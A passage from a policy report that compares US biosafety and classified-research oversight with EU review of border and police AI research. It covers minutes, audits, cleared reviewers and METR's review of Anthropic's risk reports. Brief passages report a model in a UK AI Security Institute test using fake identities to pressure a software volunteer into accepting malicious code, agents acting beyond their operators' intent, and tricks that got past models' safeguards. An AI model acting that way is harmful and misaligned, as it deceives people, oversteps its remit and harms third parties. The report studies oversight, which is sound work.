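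After the article appeared, other governments and independent lawyers could debate whether the treaty allowed such work. They still could not read the legal opinions or confirm that the projects had stayed within the limits the officials described. The Pentagon still had no outside reviewer and continued to rely on its own compliance groups.

The internal disagreement suggests that at least some officials took the treaty seriously, but a foreign government could not have known that. If it had discovered the bomblet by spying, it would have seen a country secretly testing a germ weapon, and might have started a similar programme.

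### Minutes and rosters

Universities are now more open about ordinary laboratory safety than the government was about its riskiest grants. Each institution that receives NIH money for work with engineered genetic material has an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews the experiments and sets the precautions. Since 1 June 2025, NIH has published the members' names and roles, and institutions have had to post approved minutes online, which people previously had to request (NIH, *Implementation Update*, 2025).

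The usefulness of the minutes varies. One set from Virginia Tech, from autumn 2025, describes an open meeting and gives the number of members who voted for each decision. Texas A&M University–San Antonio's *IBC Meeting Minutes* (2025) records a 48-minute meeting at which members acknowledged a confidentiality statement. The chair declared a conflict of interest as the lead researcher on the project under discussion, but the minutes do not describe the project, apparently because NIH's rules did not cover it. They list seven people present but eight votes to adjourn, probably because of a slip or a late arrival. An outsider could at least notice the discrepancy and ask about it.

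Reports of accidents are harder to get. Institutions must report significant accidents to NIH, and the public can request those reports under the Freedom of Information Act. Judicial Watch (2022), a conservative group that often sues for government records, published a set of more than 1,000 pages. In one case, the Mayo Clinic's biosafety office did not receive a report of a February 2020 incident until more than six weeks later. The pages also contain staff names, telephone numbers and email addresses, which an outsider does not need in order to judge how a laboratory handled an accident.

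Some of the most important oversight happens in correspondence that never appears in minutes. The Intercept (2022) reported that NIH objected to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's plan for accidents with modified H5N1, which would have had exposed researchers quarantine at home even if their risk of infection was high. NIH threatened to end the grant unless the university changed the plan. The confidential review seems to have worked here. But NIH both funded and oversaw the laboratory, and its oversight staff had a reputation for timidity, so the public had good reason to want to see the exchange.

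### NIH's draft policy of August 2026

NIH now proposes to publish much more. Its draft biosafety policy was open for comment until 19 October 2026 and would take effect six months after NIH issues a final version. The table draws on the draft and on a comparison by NIH (2026).

| | Current rules | Draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Research covered | Work with engineered genetic material | Laboratory research with biohazards in general, including natural germs that cause human disease |
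| Committee members | NIH publishes the names | The institution publishes an up-to-date list |
| Minutes | The institution publishes them | The same, on a required template |
| Serious incidents | The public can request the reports | The institution publishes the report and NIH's final response |
| Lesser incidents | Reports often stay inside the institution | The institution publishes the report |

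NIH's draft template for minutes (2026) would require committees to record the risks they identified, the precautions they chose and their reasons. They could black out trade secrets and details that would "directly compromise institutional or national security", but not the names of committee members or lead researchers. At least two voting members would have to come from outside the institution.

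In its draft incident form, NIH (2026) asks for a timeline, the cause and the corrective action, in plain language where possible. Apart from the lead researcher, the form identifies people only by job title, and it leaves out building names and room numbers. The Judicial Watch release shows why this is sensible. If authors know from the start that the public will read a report, they can protect their colleagues and still explain what went wrong.

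Comparing laboratories would be difficult under the draft. The Congressional Research Service found that no single repository collects all incident reports, and institutions would still publish theirs on their own websites. With thousands of biosafety committees, a journalist who wanted to know how often a certain type of glove fails would have to search many pages. NIH would publish an annual summary of incidents, which could help if it is detailed enough.

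Publicity might also discourage people from reporting mistakes, so the draft proposes a national centre to which institutions could send confidential reports of near misses. The centre would remove identifying details and analyse the data. NIH would not use these reports to punish anyone or cut funding, unless the incident caused an infection or a release into the environment. An institution might describe an embarrassing accident as a near miss and report it only to the centre. To limit this, the draft requires a public report of any incident in the two highest-security types of laboratory, including those where staff were only potentially exposed.

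## Which parts of the biology rules would work for security AI

EU officials could adopt some of the US rules for dangerous biology research, because several of them have little to do with germs. The table compares the July 2026 policy with the EU's security and ethics appraisals.

| | EU security research | US biology policy of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | A "yes" in the security or ethics table, a problem that the funder's staff notice, or a topic flagged as security-sensitive | A judgement by the researcher or the funding agency that the work may be DGOF research |
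| Who decides | National experts set security conditions and ethics experts set ethics conditions; the funder awards the grant | The ITPRB makes a recommendation; the funding agency awards the grant |
| Reviewers' independence | Security experts usually work for national authorities or ministries; ethics experts are independent of the consortium | Members must have no conflicts of interest, but funding agencies set up the body and officials sit on it |
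| Stage | Before the grant, with possible checks during the project | Before the grant, then at least yearly checks of reviewed projects |
| Treatment of rights | The ethics appraisal covers privacy, data protection and non-discrimination | No separate rights review; the harms it names concern health, farming, the economy, national security and the environment |
| What the public can read | Overall totals; outsiders have to request a project's ethics report | Reviewers' names and an annual report on recommendations, without sensitive information |
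| Audit | Checks on selected projects, and an ethics audit after a substantial breach | An optional random audit of up to 25% of negative attestations each year |
| Penalties | A smaller grant or termination | Loss of current funding and up to five years without federal life-science funding |

The EU procedures do more to protect rights, and the US policy goes further on publication and random audits. But the US rules have hardly begun to operate, so nobody knows yet how well they work.

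### Rules that do not depend on biology

EU applicants already answer questions about misuse and rights, and what they write can bind them later. An attestation would add a named person who signs for every answer, including each "no", and who could lose future funding if an answer is false. In the US, the lead researcher signs and the university vouches for the answer. Responsibility is less clear in an EU consortium, where a university may train the model, a company may turn it into a product, and a border authority may supply the data. Each partner could sign for its own part, but someone, probably the coordinator, would also have to sign for the whole system, because parts that are harmless separately can be harmful when combined.

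Signed answers work best for questions of fact. A developer knows whether the software scores individuals, and an investigator could prove that a "no" was false. Whether the software could harm society is partly a matter of opinion, so it would be better for applicants to sign a description of what the system does and for reviewers to judge the possible harm.

Random audits would show how often applicants wrongly answer "no". Suppose 1,000 projects have declared no ethical issues and 30 of them were wrong to do so. If reviewers examined 100 at random and recognised every mistake, they would find three on average and have about a 4% chance of finding none. The Commission has no such estimate now. The sample should also include projects that screeners cleared, since most funded projects pass without conditions.

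The White House science office can also re-examine some studies to check whether agencies apply the U.S. policy consistently. The Commission could similarly give the same proposal to two panels and compare their conclusions.

A duty to stop and report may suit security AI better than biology. A virologist cannot always know which surprise to look for, but a consortium can agree in advance to stop a trial and inform the funder within 24 hours if the gap in false-alarm rates between nationalities reaches a set size. The rule would also need a minimum number of travellers per group, because if the normal false-alarm rate is 5%, a group of 20 will produce two or more false alarms by chance about one time in four.

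Stopping work also means something different for software. A virus can stay in the freezer, but every partner in a consortium may have a copy of an AI model, and they would all have to stop using and sharing it.

Germany's experience shows that reviewers can publish some decisions without exposing the research. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) reports that the country's local ethics committees for security-relevant research discussed at least 124 cases between 2016 and 2023 and gave outright negative advice on nine. It also gives some reasons for 2022 and 2023. One committee advised against an energy project that it considered arms cooperation, and another against a project whose Chinese partners were known to work with the military.

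The German figures have large gaps because they come from a voluntary survey. Only 72 of the 142 contact persons took part in the latest round, and they did not even name the subject for half of the 30 projects they reported. The EU funder could do better by compiling an annual report from its own files. The report should give the actual reason for each refusal, which the formal decision on EMERALD did not.

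Reviewers could use such a record too. Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, suggest an anonymised register of decisions on biological AI models, partly to measure how often reviewers disagree about similar cases.

### Why a list of dangerous outcomes is harder to write

The seven outcomes in the US policy are hard to translate into computing. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023) tried to translate an earlier, nearly identical list in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, which the EU's research programme helped fund. They use "dual use" to mean that something can be used for both benefit and harm. In their version, disrupting immunity becomes outpacing defences such as watermarks and fact-checking tools. A wider host range becomes a wider range of attackers, because models are easy to copy, and a more susceptible population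 becomes a society that depends on AI-generated text.

These analogies are clever, but they describe the technology as a whole. Grinbaum and Adomaitis conclude that research on powerful generative AI belongs in the category of concern, including work on large language models, the systems behind chatbots. A biologist can use the original list to pick out a few risky experiments among thousands of harmless ones, but a funder using the AI version would have to review almost every project that develops a language model. Grinbaum and Adomaitis mainly want developers to test their models, with help from independent testers, and publish the results; they do not want to ban such research.

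The biology rules are easier to adapt to AI that works on biology itself. In *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) keep the outcomes from the 2024 US policy and match each one with AI capabilities that could help someone achieve it. They recommend judging a model by these capabilities rather than by a list of pathogens, which could miss new threats. They would start with capabilities that could contribute to a pandemic. When they wrote, researchers had fully demonstrated only one of their examples, the design of virus variants that evade immunity.

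A threshold based on computing power would be simpler to apply. Under a 2023 executive order, US developers had to report models trained mainly on biological sequences if training took more than 10²³ operations. The incoming administration revoked the order in January 2025. Such a threshold would be nearly useless for border technology, because a risk score that affects millions of travellers can come from a small statistical model trained on an office computer.

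Software is also harder to contain than a germ. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) recommends combining safeguards on models with checks on the companies that make DNA, because someone who designs a virus on a computer still has to produce it. Nextgov reported that technology executives, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, called in June for mandatory screening of DNA orders. Someone who copies a face-recognition model needs only cameras and a computer to use it. The nearest equivalent to a DNA order is probably access to an official database, such as a watchlist or the records of past border checks, which public authorities already control.

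### Reviewing a model before anyone builds it

Hanke and colleagues have made the most detailed recent proposal for applying biology-style review to AI. They argue that safeguards often come too late, because developers release many biological models openly and then cannot recall them. They cite an analysis of more than 1,100 such models, of which fewer than 1.5% had any safeguards against misuse. Under their proposal, either of two conditions would trigger a review before training:

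- researchers can reasonably expect the model to have a dangerous capability, such as predicting how a virus could evade immunity
- the training data falls into one of the upper four of five proposed "Biosecurity Data Levels", which grade data by how much it could contribute to misuse.

Reviewers would then assess the risks and benefits separately, combine the results, and recommend precautions. They could advise developers to leave out some training data or limit access to approved users. As a last resort, they could recommend not building the model. The process would be voluntary at first and become mandatory for models with pandemic-level risks if it proved useful. Hanke and colleagues leave numerical scores and cut-offs to expert working groups.

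The phrase "reasonably expect" is a weakness because it closely resembles "reasonably anticipated", which caused confusion in the old US biology rules. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), which Hanke co-wrote, criticises that wording as vague. Hanke and colleagues admit that even experts apply it differently, which is one reason they add the condition about data. It is easier for a researcher to check what is in a dataset than to predict what a model will learn from it.

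The US government has moved away from this kind of review for now. Its 2024 policy recommended voluntary reviews of some computational work, but the July 2026 policy only sets up a group of officials to monitor the field.

Hanke and colleagues consider early review more practical for biological models than for general-purpose AI, because developers often build a biological model for one task and know that task from the start. This argument also applies well to much border and police AI. The team behind a border risk score knows before training that the system will score travellers, even if it does not know how accurate the score will be. The generality of AI is therefore a good objection to reviewing every language model early, but a weaker one to reviewing the tools that police and border guards order.

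For these tools, a list of functions would probably work better than a list of outcomes. It could include scoring individuals, identifying them by their faces, inferring whether they are lying, and drawing links between them from seized data. The annex of high-risk uses in the EU's AI Act already contains much of this list. The Act does not apply to most research, but the funder could use the annex to select projects for review. It would also help to select projects by their data, and review any that train a model on messages from seized phones or on records of past border searches.

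The separate review of benefits may be especially useful. Hanke and colleagues would have developers explain what benefit they expect, when and under what conditions, and whether a less risky approach could achieve it. They acknowledge that methods for judging benefits are still underdeveloped, but even a basic review would have raised doubts about iBorderCtrl's lie detector, because its scientific basis was weak. If reviewers doubt that a tool works, they can object to testing it on travellers without a precise estimate of its risks.

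Other proposals rely more on researchers and their institutions. In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research*, Brenneis (2025) recommends checklists, pre-registration and review by research ethics committees, all adapted to AI. Pre-registration means recording a study's plan before the work begins, so others can later see what changed. For security AI, a consortium could record, before it sees any results, which groups it will compare and which error rates it would accept.

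### Misuse by others and harm by the intended user

Biology reviewers mainly ask whether research should go ahead or be published, given the risk of accidents or misuse by others. Rights reviewers have to ask what the intended user will do with a system that works as planned. A panel set up to assess accidents and misuse by others could approve a discriminatory border tool.

Suppose such a panel reviews the border risk score and asks whether smugglers could steal the model or learn how to get a low score. The consortium satisfies the panel by promising to encrypt the model, restrict access to it and leave the alarm threshold out of its publications. At the border, the tool wrongly flags travellers of one nationality five times as often as others. Nobody has stolen or misused anything, and the panel's conditions make the pattern harder for outsiders to discover.

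Adding an ethicist to the panel might not be enough. The ITPRB must include experts in ethics, cybersecurity, law enforcement and many other fields, but the policy does not mention discrimination or data protection. More importantly, members would have to treat lawful official use as part of their task, because an expert on discrimination could do little to prevent it if allowed to comment only on theft and sabotage.

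A broader definition of harm solves only part of the problem. The German committees' definition includes harm to human dignity and freedom as well as to life and health, but it concerns research that others could misuse. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert include a case study of software that predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs. They describe the risk as the possible illegal collection of sensitive data, for example in countries where homosexuality is a crime. But the police in such a country might be acting legally, and the harm to the people they arrest would be just as serious.

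Rights review can also miss security risks. A team could show that its tool makes equally few mistakes about every nationality and still store it so carelessly that a criminal group steals it. The two kinds of review should therefore be done together, and a good result on one should not offset a bad result on the other. The computer science department at the University of Hamburg already uses a single ethics questionnaire that covers the welfare of test subjects, data protection and possible misuse or military use.

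Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, propose a scoring rule that would prevent this kind of trade-off. They would classify research on AI that deceives people into four levels, modelled on biological laboratory safety levels. Reviewers would rate how many ethical principles misuse could violate, how severe the harm could be, whether anyone could reverse it, how many people it could affect, and whether it would fall mainly on vulnerable people. The worst of these five ratings would decide the level, whatever the researchers intend.

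Under this rule, a border risk score might do fairly well on severity, if most people it wrongly flags face only an hour of questions. It would do badly on scale and vulnerability, because it would assess every traveller, including asylum seekers. Averaging the ratings could hide this problem. But almost any border tool affects vulnerable people, so the rule might put nearly all such tools at the highest level and give reviewers little help in deciding which to examine first.

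The precautions would also need to change. At the highest level, Starace and colleagues require notice to a regulator, an outside security audit, and restrictions on publication. Restricting publication makes sense for a method of deception that others could copy, but for a discriminatory risk score it could hide evidence of the discrimination. The funder should therefore restrict only details that would help someone misuse the tool, and require an outside audit for either kind of harm.

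Starace and colleagues also want researchers at the two highest levels to develop ways of detecting and reducing the harm alongside the risky capability. This requirement would work well for security AI. A consortium that builds a risk score could be required to build a bias test and deliver it with the software, so that the border authority could repeat the test on its own travellers.

### The case against another review

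The most obvious drawback is delay. EU security projects already go through two appraisals, and the Commission recently simplified one of them to save applicants work. A broader worry, which prompted the interviews in *Virologist Opinions*, is that poorly designed rules could limit the benefits of AI without doing much to reduce biological risk. The German committees took between one week and three months per case. A three-year research project can probably absorb that delay, but a start-up running out of money may not. The best response is to review few projects, alongside the existing appraisals and with a deadline. Hanke and colleagues expect their process to cover only a small fraction of biological models.

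Finding qualified reviewers would be harder than paying them. If five reviewers each spent five days on a project at €600 a day, the review would cost €15,000, or about 0.3% of iBorderCtrl's €4.5 million grant. But few people understand machine learning, discrimination law and border work, and even fewer of them have a security clearance. Hanke and colleagues warn that giving existing review boards more work without more capacity could make all their reviews worse. Many German committees already lack staff, and their contact persons estimate that fewer than half of the researchers at their institutions know about the committees. Sharing reviewers would help, and 15 Bavarian universities do this through a joint ethics committee.

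More review can add paperwork without improving judgement. Grinbaum and Adomaitis argue that earlier US guidance on dual-use biology had little lasting effect on science, partly because scientists could not put its language into practice. They had to consider scenarios that were "highly unlikely but still credible". Questions about a system's functions and error rates would be easier to answer, though these could also become a formality if consultants sold model answers.

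Researchers might also avoid the rules by using private money. Grinbaum and Adomaitis consider this a serious weakness of any such system for generative AI, because private companies fund most of the work. Hanke and colleagues add that developers could move to countries with weaker oversight. Such avoidance is less of a problem for border and police technology, because the main customers are public authorities. A company can develop a risk score with its own money, but it needs a government to buy the score and usually to supply the data. The authority could require the same review before buying, whoever paid for the research, although this would not stop sales to governments outside the EU.

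The German and Austrian constitutions also protect scientists' right to choose their research. This right is a strong argument against a general ban and helps explain why the German committees mostly give advice. It is a weaker argument against conditions on a grant, since a researcher who dislikes them can still do the work without that money, as long as the work is legal.

The most serious objection is that a new review could increase secrecy. Reviewers whose job is to imagine misuse may come to see every published detail as a risk. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends dual-use review for AI systems that carry out research, but also warns that too much secrecy can obstruct independent safety research. Grinbaum and Adomaitis point out that restrictions could be particularly hard on small or little-known teams, which may struggle to meet the requirements.

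The EU could reduce this danger by not letting the new reviewers restrict deliverables. The reviewers could set conditions for a trial, demand a test for bias or advise against funding the project. Any restriction would still have to go through the security appraisal, where the reviewers could object if the restriction would hide evidence about people's rights.

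## Ways to check research that cannot be published

A funder that restricts a test report can still let somebody outside the project check it. Governments, universities and companies have tried several ways to do this, which differ mainly in who reads the evidence and how much that person may tell others. The judges in Breyer's case also read secret documents, but only after a lawsuit, whereas a funder could build most of the methods below into a grant from the start.

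### A public report with a restricted annex

The cheapest method is to publish the main performance figures and put the dangerous details in a restricted annex, as suggested earlier for the border project's ethics report. Outsiders can then judge whether the conclusions follow from the published figures, but not whether the annex supports those figures. Researchers may also be tempted to put embarrassing results in the annex.

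The risk reports of the AI company Anthropic are a useful test of this method because the company has shared unpublished versions and other internal material with METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by one of Anthropic's models and found most of the evidence clearly presented. In May, METR (2026) found that another report, on the risks of automating AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion. That report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too crudely worded to show much about the risk. METR also noted that it had not reviewed whether Anthropic was right to leave the non-public evidence out of the published version.

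Anthropic's August report shows how a public version can mislead without being false. The public version said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks were low but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

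A border consortium's public report could say "under 10% false alarms" when the confidential report gives 9.8%. To prevent this, someone who wrote neither report should read both and confirm that the public one gives the same figures and includes every serious finding.

### Cleared outside reviewers

That person needs a security clearance if the annex is classified at CONFIDENTIEL or above. The United States has rules for classified research on human subjects, which is a similar situation. President Clinton issued them in a March 1997 memorandum, after an advisory committee investigated the government's Cold War radiation experiments. The Federal Register's *Strengthened Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research* (1997) contains the full text.

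The advisory committee had wanted a panel made up entirely of nongovernmental experts and citizens, all with security clearances, to approve each project. Clinton asked only that each institutional review board, the committee that approves research on people, include one nongovernmental member with a clearance. But he also gave any member who opposes a project the right to appeal to the head of the agency, and then to the director of the White House science office, who can decide the case or convene a new board of cleared outsiders. Agency heads must personally approve every project and report the number of projects and participants each year to the science office, which must publish the totals in the Federal Register.

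Much of this depended on agencies writing new rules, and at least one was very slow. According to Aftergood's *New Rules on Classified Human Subject Research at the Dept of Energy* (2016), lawyers at the Department of Energy, which runs the US nuclear weapons laboratories, decided only in 2015 that the memorandum applied to the department. The department's *Protection of Human Subjects in Classified Research* (2016) then barred current, but not former, federal employees and contractors at its sites from serving as the outside member. It also weakened one safeguard by letting a lower official approve a project after deciding whether to brief the Secretary, although the memorandum requires the agency head's personal approval.

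The public has learned a little from all this. The Federation of American Scientists' *Classified Human Subjects Research Continues at DOE* (2018) reported a dozen classified projects with names such as Moose Drool and Idaho Bailiff. The Black Vault, a website that collects US government records, counts ten on the same list. It requested the next year's list in March 2019 and received one page in January 2026. The page gives titles, numbers of participants, review dates and a risk level, which is "minimal" for every project. Tristan, for example, had 99 participants. The page does not include what researchers did to them or why.

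An outsider can confirm that the research exists and that a board considered the risk minimal, but cannot tell whether the board was right or whether any member disagreed. Publishing the number of appeals each year would show whether the outside members ever object, without revealing anything about the projects.

One outside member would be too few to review security AI. The reviewers would need to know about both machine learning and discrimination, so the EU funder could keep a small group of such experts security-cleared in advance. It should also let these reviewers publish a dissent after a security officer has removed any classified detail.

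### Review before the money is released

Reviewers need no clearance if they examine a project at the proposal stage, before it has produced anything secret. Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review examines projects at this stage. Researchers who win money from a participating programme cannot receive it until they have written a statement describing how their work could harm society and what they will do about it. A panel of academics from several disciplines reads the statement and discusses changes with them.

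*Ethics and society review* (Bernstein, Levi, Magnus and colleagues, 2021) evaluated the panel's first year, when it reviewed 41 proposals from a large AI grant programme. The panel's most common concerns were harm to minority groups, failure to involve affected people, unrepresentative data, and dual use in the benefit–harm sense. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the process had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to use it again. The survey was small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 58% figure was 37% to 77%. Researchers were also reporting on themselves, so the result does not show that their projects did less harm.

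Unlike the EU's ethics appraisal, Stanford's method requires every applicant to complete a conversation while the research design is still easy to change. The panel can certify that researchers considered a risk and made a specific promise, but it cannot know whether they will keep the promise or whether a border detector will work in fog. The panel is also part of the university that employs the researchers. An EU version could use reviewers from other institutions and make each promise a deliverable.

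### Committees that publish their minutes

A standing committee can follow a tool over time and publish records of its discussions. In England's West Midlands, the police and crime commissioner and the police force set up an ethics committee in 2019 to advise on the force's data projects. Its members come from outside the force and include academics and lawyers. The committee receives papers from police analysts, questions the analysts about them, and publishes its minutes and many of the papers.

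In 2020, experts reviewed a system called Most Serious Violence for ethical problems. It was meant to predict who would commit a first serious offence with a gun or knife within two years, and was part of a national programme funded by the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. Its developers had claimed that up to 75% of its predictions were right, but they then found a coding error in the data they had used to train it, and the real figure was far lower. All the experts rejected the system, according to Matt Burgess's *Police built an AI to predict violent crime. It was seriously flawed* (Wired UK, 2020).

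The developers, not the committee, found the error, but a journalist could report it because the committee had published the documents. In an EU project, the same admission might have gone into a confidential progress report. The committee also showed that police can discuss a tool's accuracy in public without telling criminals how to avoid it.

The chief constable can reject the committee's advice, and the committee depends on the police to bring it projects. It would also have more trouble with classified tools. If members discussed these in closed session and published a single line, the minutes would be little more useful than the Energy Department's list. A committee for border research could at least publish the title of every closed item, the time spent on it, the vote and, in general terms, the reasons for any objection.

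### Auditors and parliamentary committees

Auditors and inspectors general usually begin their work after decisions have been made, but they have a legal right to see the records. They can therefore check whether officials followed their own rules, even if the public can never read the files.

In March 2020, the US Justice Department's inspector general reported on a sample of 29 FBI applications to a special court for permission to monitor people in national security cases. These applications are among the FBI's most secret documents. For each one, the FBI requires agents to keep a file that supports every factual statement. The FBI could not find the files for four of the applications, and the other 25 all contained apparent errors or unsupported statements, about 20 each on average. Readers learned how common the problem was without seeing any of the applications. The Justice Department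 later told the court that only two of the errors it found were material, but outsiders could not verify this.

An auditor could use the same method on border research by selecting 30 projects, comparing each consortium's public claims with the restricted test results, and reporting how many claims the results supported. The random audits of attestations in the US biology policy are a narrower version of this. The European Court of Auditors could make such comparisons for EU grants, although a financial audit may never cover whether a detector treats people fairly.

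Legal independence does not protect auditors completely. President Trump dismissed about 17 US inspectors general in January 2025. Parliamentary oversight has similar weaknesses. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee can read classified material, but it sends its reports to the prime minister before publication. Its report on Russian interference went unreleased for nine months in 2019–20.

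Ordinary parliamentary committees see fewer secrets but can ask awkward questions in public. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI to object that the chair of ARIA, a public research funder, was keeping that post while taking a lobbying role at Anthropic. She asked what assessment the government had made of the conflict and how it would protect commercially valuable information that ARIA obtains through its funding. She needed no security clearance to raise these questions about the funder's independence, which matters as much as the independence of its reviewers.

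### Time limits

Under the last method, the funder sets a date on which a document becomes public unless somebody gives a new reason to keep it secret. Once it is public, anyone can compare the evidence with what officials claimed at the time, so the method needs no special reviewer.

Old records can expose abuses in secret research, but the radiation experiments show that this can take decades. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working with the US atomic bomb programme injected 18 people with plutonium, in most cases without telling them what it was. The Albuquerque Tribune identified several of the victims in 1993. Clinton set up the advisory committee in January 1994, and agencies searched their archives for it. Clinton (1997), in *Statement on Protections for Human Subjects of Classified Research*, listed opening the record among the government's responses, along with improving research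 ethics and redressing past wrongs. The committee also examined current practice, and *Building Public Trust*, the government's response, repeats its finding that officials could still carry out human research in secret.

Disclosure changed the rules for later research, but by then almost all the people with plutonium in their bodies had died. It also took a reporter and a president to open the files. A release date in the grant agreement would be more reliable, but only if someone has the job of releasing the documents, because the Energy Department took almost seven years to release one harmless page.

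For AI research, 30 years is much too long to wait. A better rule would link the review date to the reason for secrecy. The funder could reconsider the secrecy of a radar's blind spots when the authority replaces the radar, and of a company's design when its patent application becomes public. It could review other documents after three years. The main danger is that secrecy will be renewed routinely, so a person outside the project should sign each extension and give a reason.

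### Government AI security institutes

Britain and the United States have public bodies that test advanced AI systems. These bodies combine several of the methods in this section, since their staff see restricted material and publish only some of the results.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests companies' models for dangerous abilities, sometimes before release. In *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026), the AI minister told Parliament that, according to results the institute published in May, the length of the cyber tasks that leading models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. Publishing such a trend gives the public important information without explaining how to carry out an attack.

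The institute has also sometimes withheld the names of models. In May 2024 it published tests of five models identified only by colour. The tests showed that simple tricks could get around the safeguards of all five, but customers could not tell which products to avoid. The institute does not certify any model as safe, which is sensible because a pass might discourage others from examining it further.

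The institute's own conduct also needs checking. The minister's statement listed it among the organisations that had reported AI agents acting beyond what their operators intended. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) links to a report on one such case. During a test by the institute, an Anthropic model used fake identities to pressure a real software volunteer to accept malicious code. The institute, which was investigating the consequences of its own test, said it had found no evidence of real-world harm.

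Parliament is the most visible reviewer. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026) announced an inquiry in which MPs questioned the institute in public on 13 October, after questioning current and former staff of AI companies. In November, the committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed gaps in British regulation, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and the lack of independent verification of safety claims. Without such powers, the institute needs the companies' goodwill. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. The National Audit Office can examine how the institute spends its money, but neither auditors nor MPs are likely to repeat its tests.

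The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department. It has published some detailed evaluations, including a September 2025 comparison of the performance and security of American models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Outsiders can check such a report more easily than a private test because they can download the DeepSeek models and repeat parts of the work. Congress, its auditors at the Government Accountability Office and the department's inspector general can investigate the center, but they are better equipped to find political pressure or a conflict of interest than to recognize a badly designed test. Both governments could reduce this weakness by letting each other's specialists repeat a few unpublished tests and report whether they got the same results.

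### What METR could establish about Anthropic

METR's latest work is an example of a review in which the reviewer sees a lot but can publish only some of it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company gives outside evaluators deep access and has them publish their reasoning, because some of the underlying information would help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. Border agencies could give nearly the same reasons for having outside reviewers check their confidential research.

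METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out how much AI was accelerating the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about 15 interviews and read internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 times or three times the earlier rate.

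Readers can understand part of this well enough to dispute it. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models on a combined index of benchmarks were growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate, though other reasonable assumptions gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The same analysis with models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models were less tuned to benchmarks than others.

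METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative because, it said, the information could accelerate other developers. The redacted material included estimates of progress in algorithms and details of bottlenecks. METR judged that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current speed-up, but outsiders cannot work through that judgement and have to take it on trust. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

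Even so, METR established several things that a company's own statement could not. It showed that the public and private versions of the August report gave different impressions. It could disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, and it listed the important subjects it could not discuss. It also revealed that Anthropic had dropped a planned check of how the company divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable, so readers know that nobody outside the company has checked this.

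METR took no payment from Anthropic, but it used the company's models for free. One team member discussed a role with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions might affect its future access to companies.

Reviewers who depend on companies for access may have to make compromises. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies could withdraw without the public learning of it. METR also set a fairly high bar for challenging redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. These compromises were probably reasonable for a voluntary pilot, but a public funder does not need to make them, because it can require access for the reviewer in the grant agreement and stop funding the consortium if it refuses.

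In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that reviewers should publish as much of their evidence as possible. Cotra, who works with METR, writes that outsiders may have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their scientific judgement. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier to tell a demanding evaluator from a friendly one. Some evidence in security research is dangerous to publish, so the rule needs exceptions, but anyone who wants to remove a figure would have to justify it.

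### The border project again

The hypothetical border project has five deliverables, and its whole ethics report is classified CONFIDENTIEL because of two pages of test results. Suppose the funder requires a separate annex for those pages, appoints two cleared reviewers, and has the consortium publish error rates without the test site or alarm threshold. Readers of the ethics report who lack clearance could then see everything except the annex, the two reviewers could also see the annex, and the public would see the error rates.

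| Deliverable | Funder | Cleared reviewer | Citizen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Requirements | Where today's sensors fail and what the authority wants | Whether those gaps justify the system | The system's purpose and its legal and ethical requirements; the rest after the authority closes the gaps |
| 2. Model design | The full method | Whether the software uses ethnicity or something closely linked to it | The kinds of data the software uses |
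| 3. Test results | Every result by site, hour and weather | Whether the published rates match the original data | False-alarm rates and the number of people tested in each group |
| 4. Ethics report | All 40 pages | Whether the two restricted pages support the other 38 | The 38 pages and the reviewers' statement |
| 5. Public summary | The full text | Whether it omits a serious problem | The full text |

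Suppose the software wrongly gave high priority to 30 of 600 people in one group (5%) and 12 of 600 in another (2%). The funder sees that most of the errors happened at night. Reviewers with security clearance recalculate the rates, run the software on new images, and find that it confuses farm workers carrying tools with smugglers carrying loads. The reviewers publish the two percentages and this explanation, but not the hours or the location. A citizen can then ask why the authority wants to use the system during the harvest.

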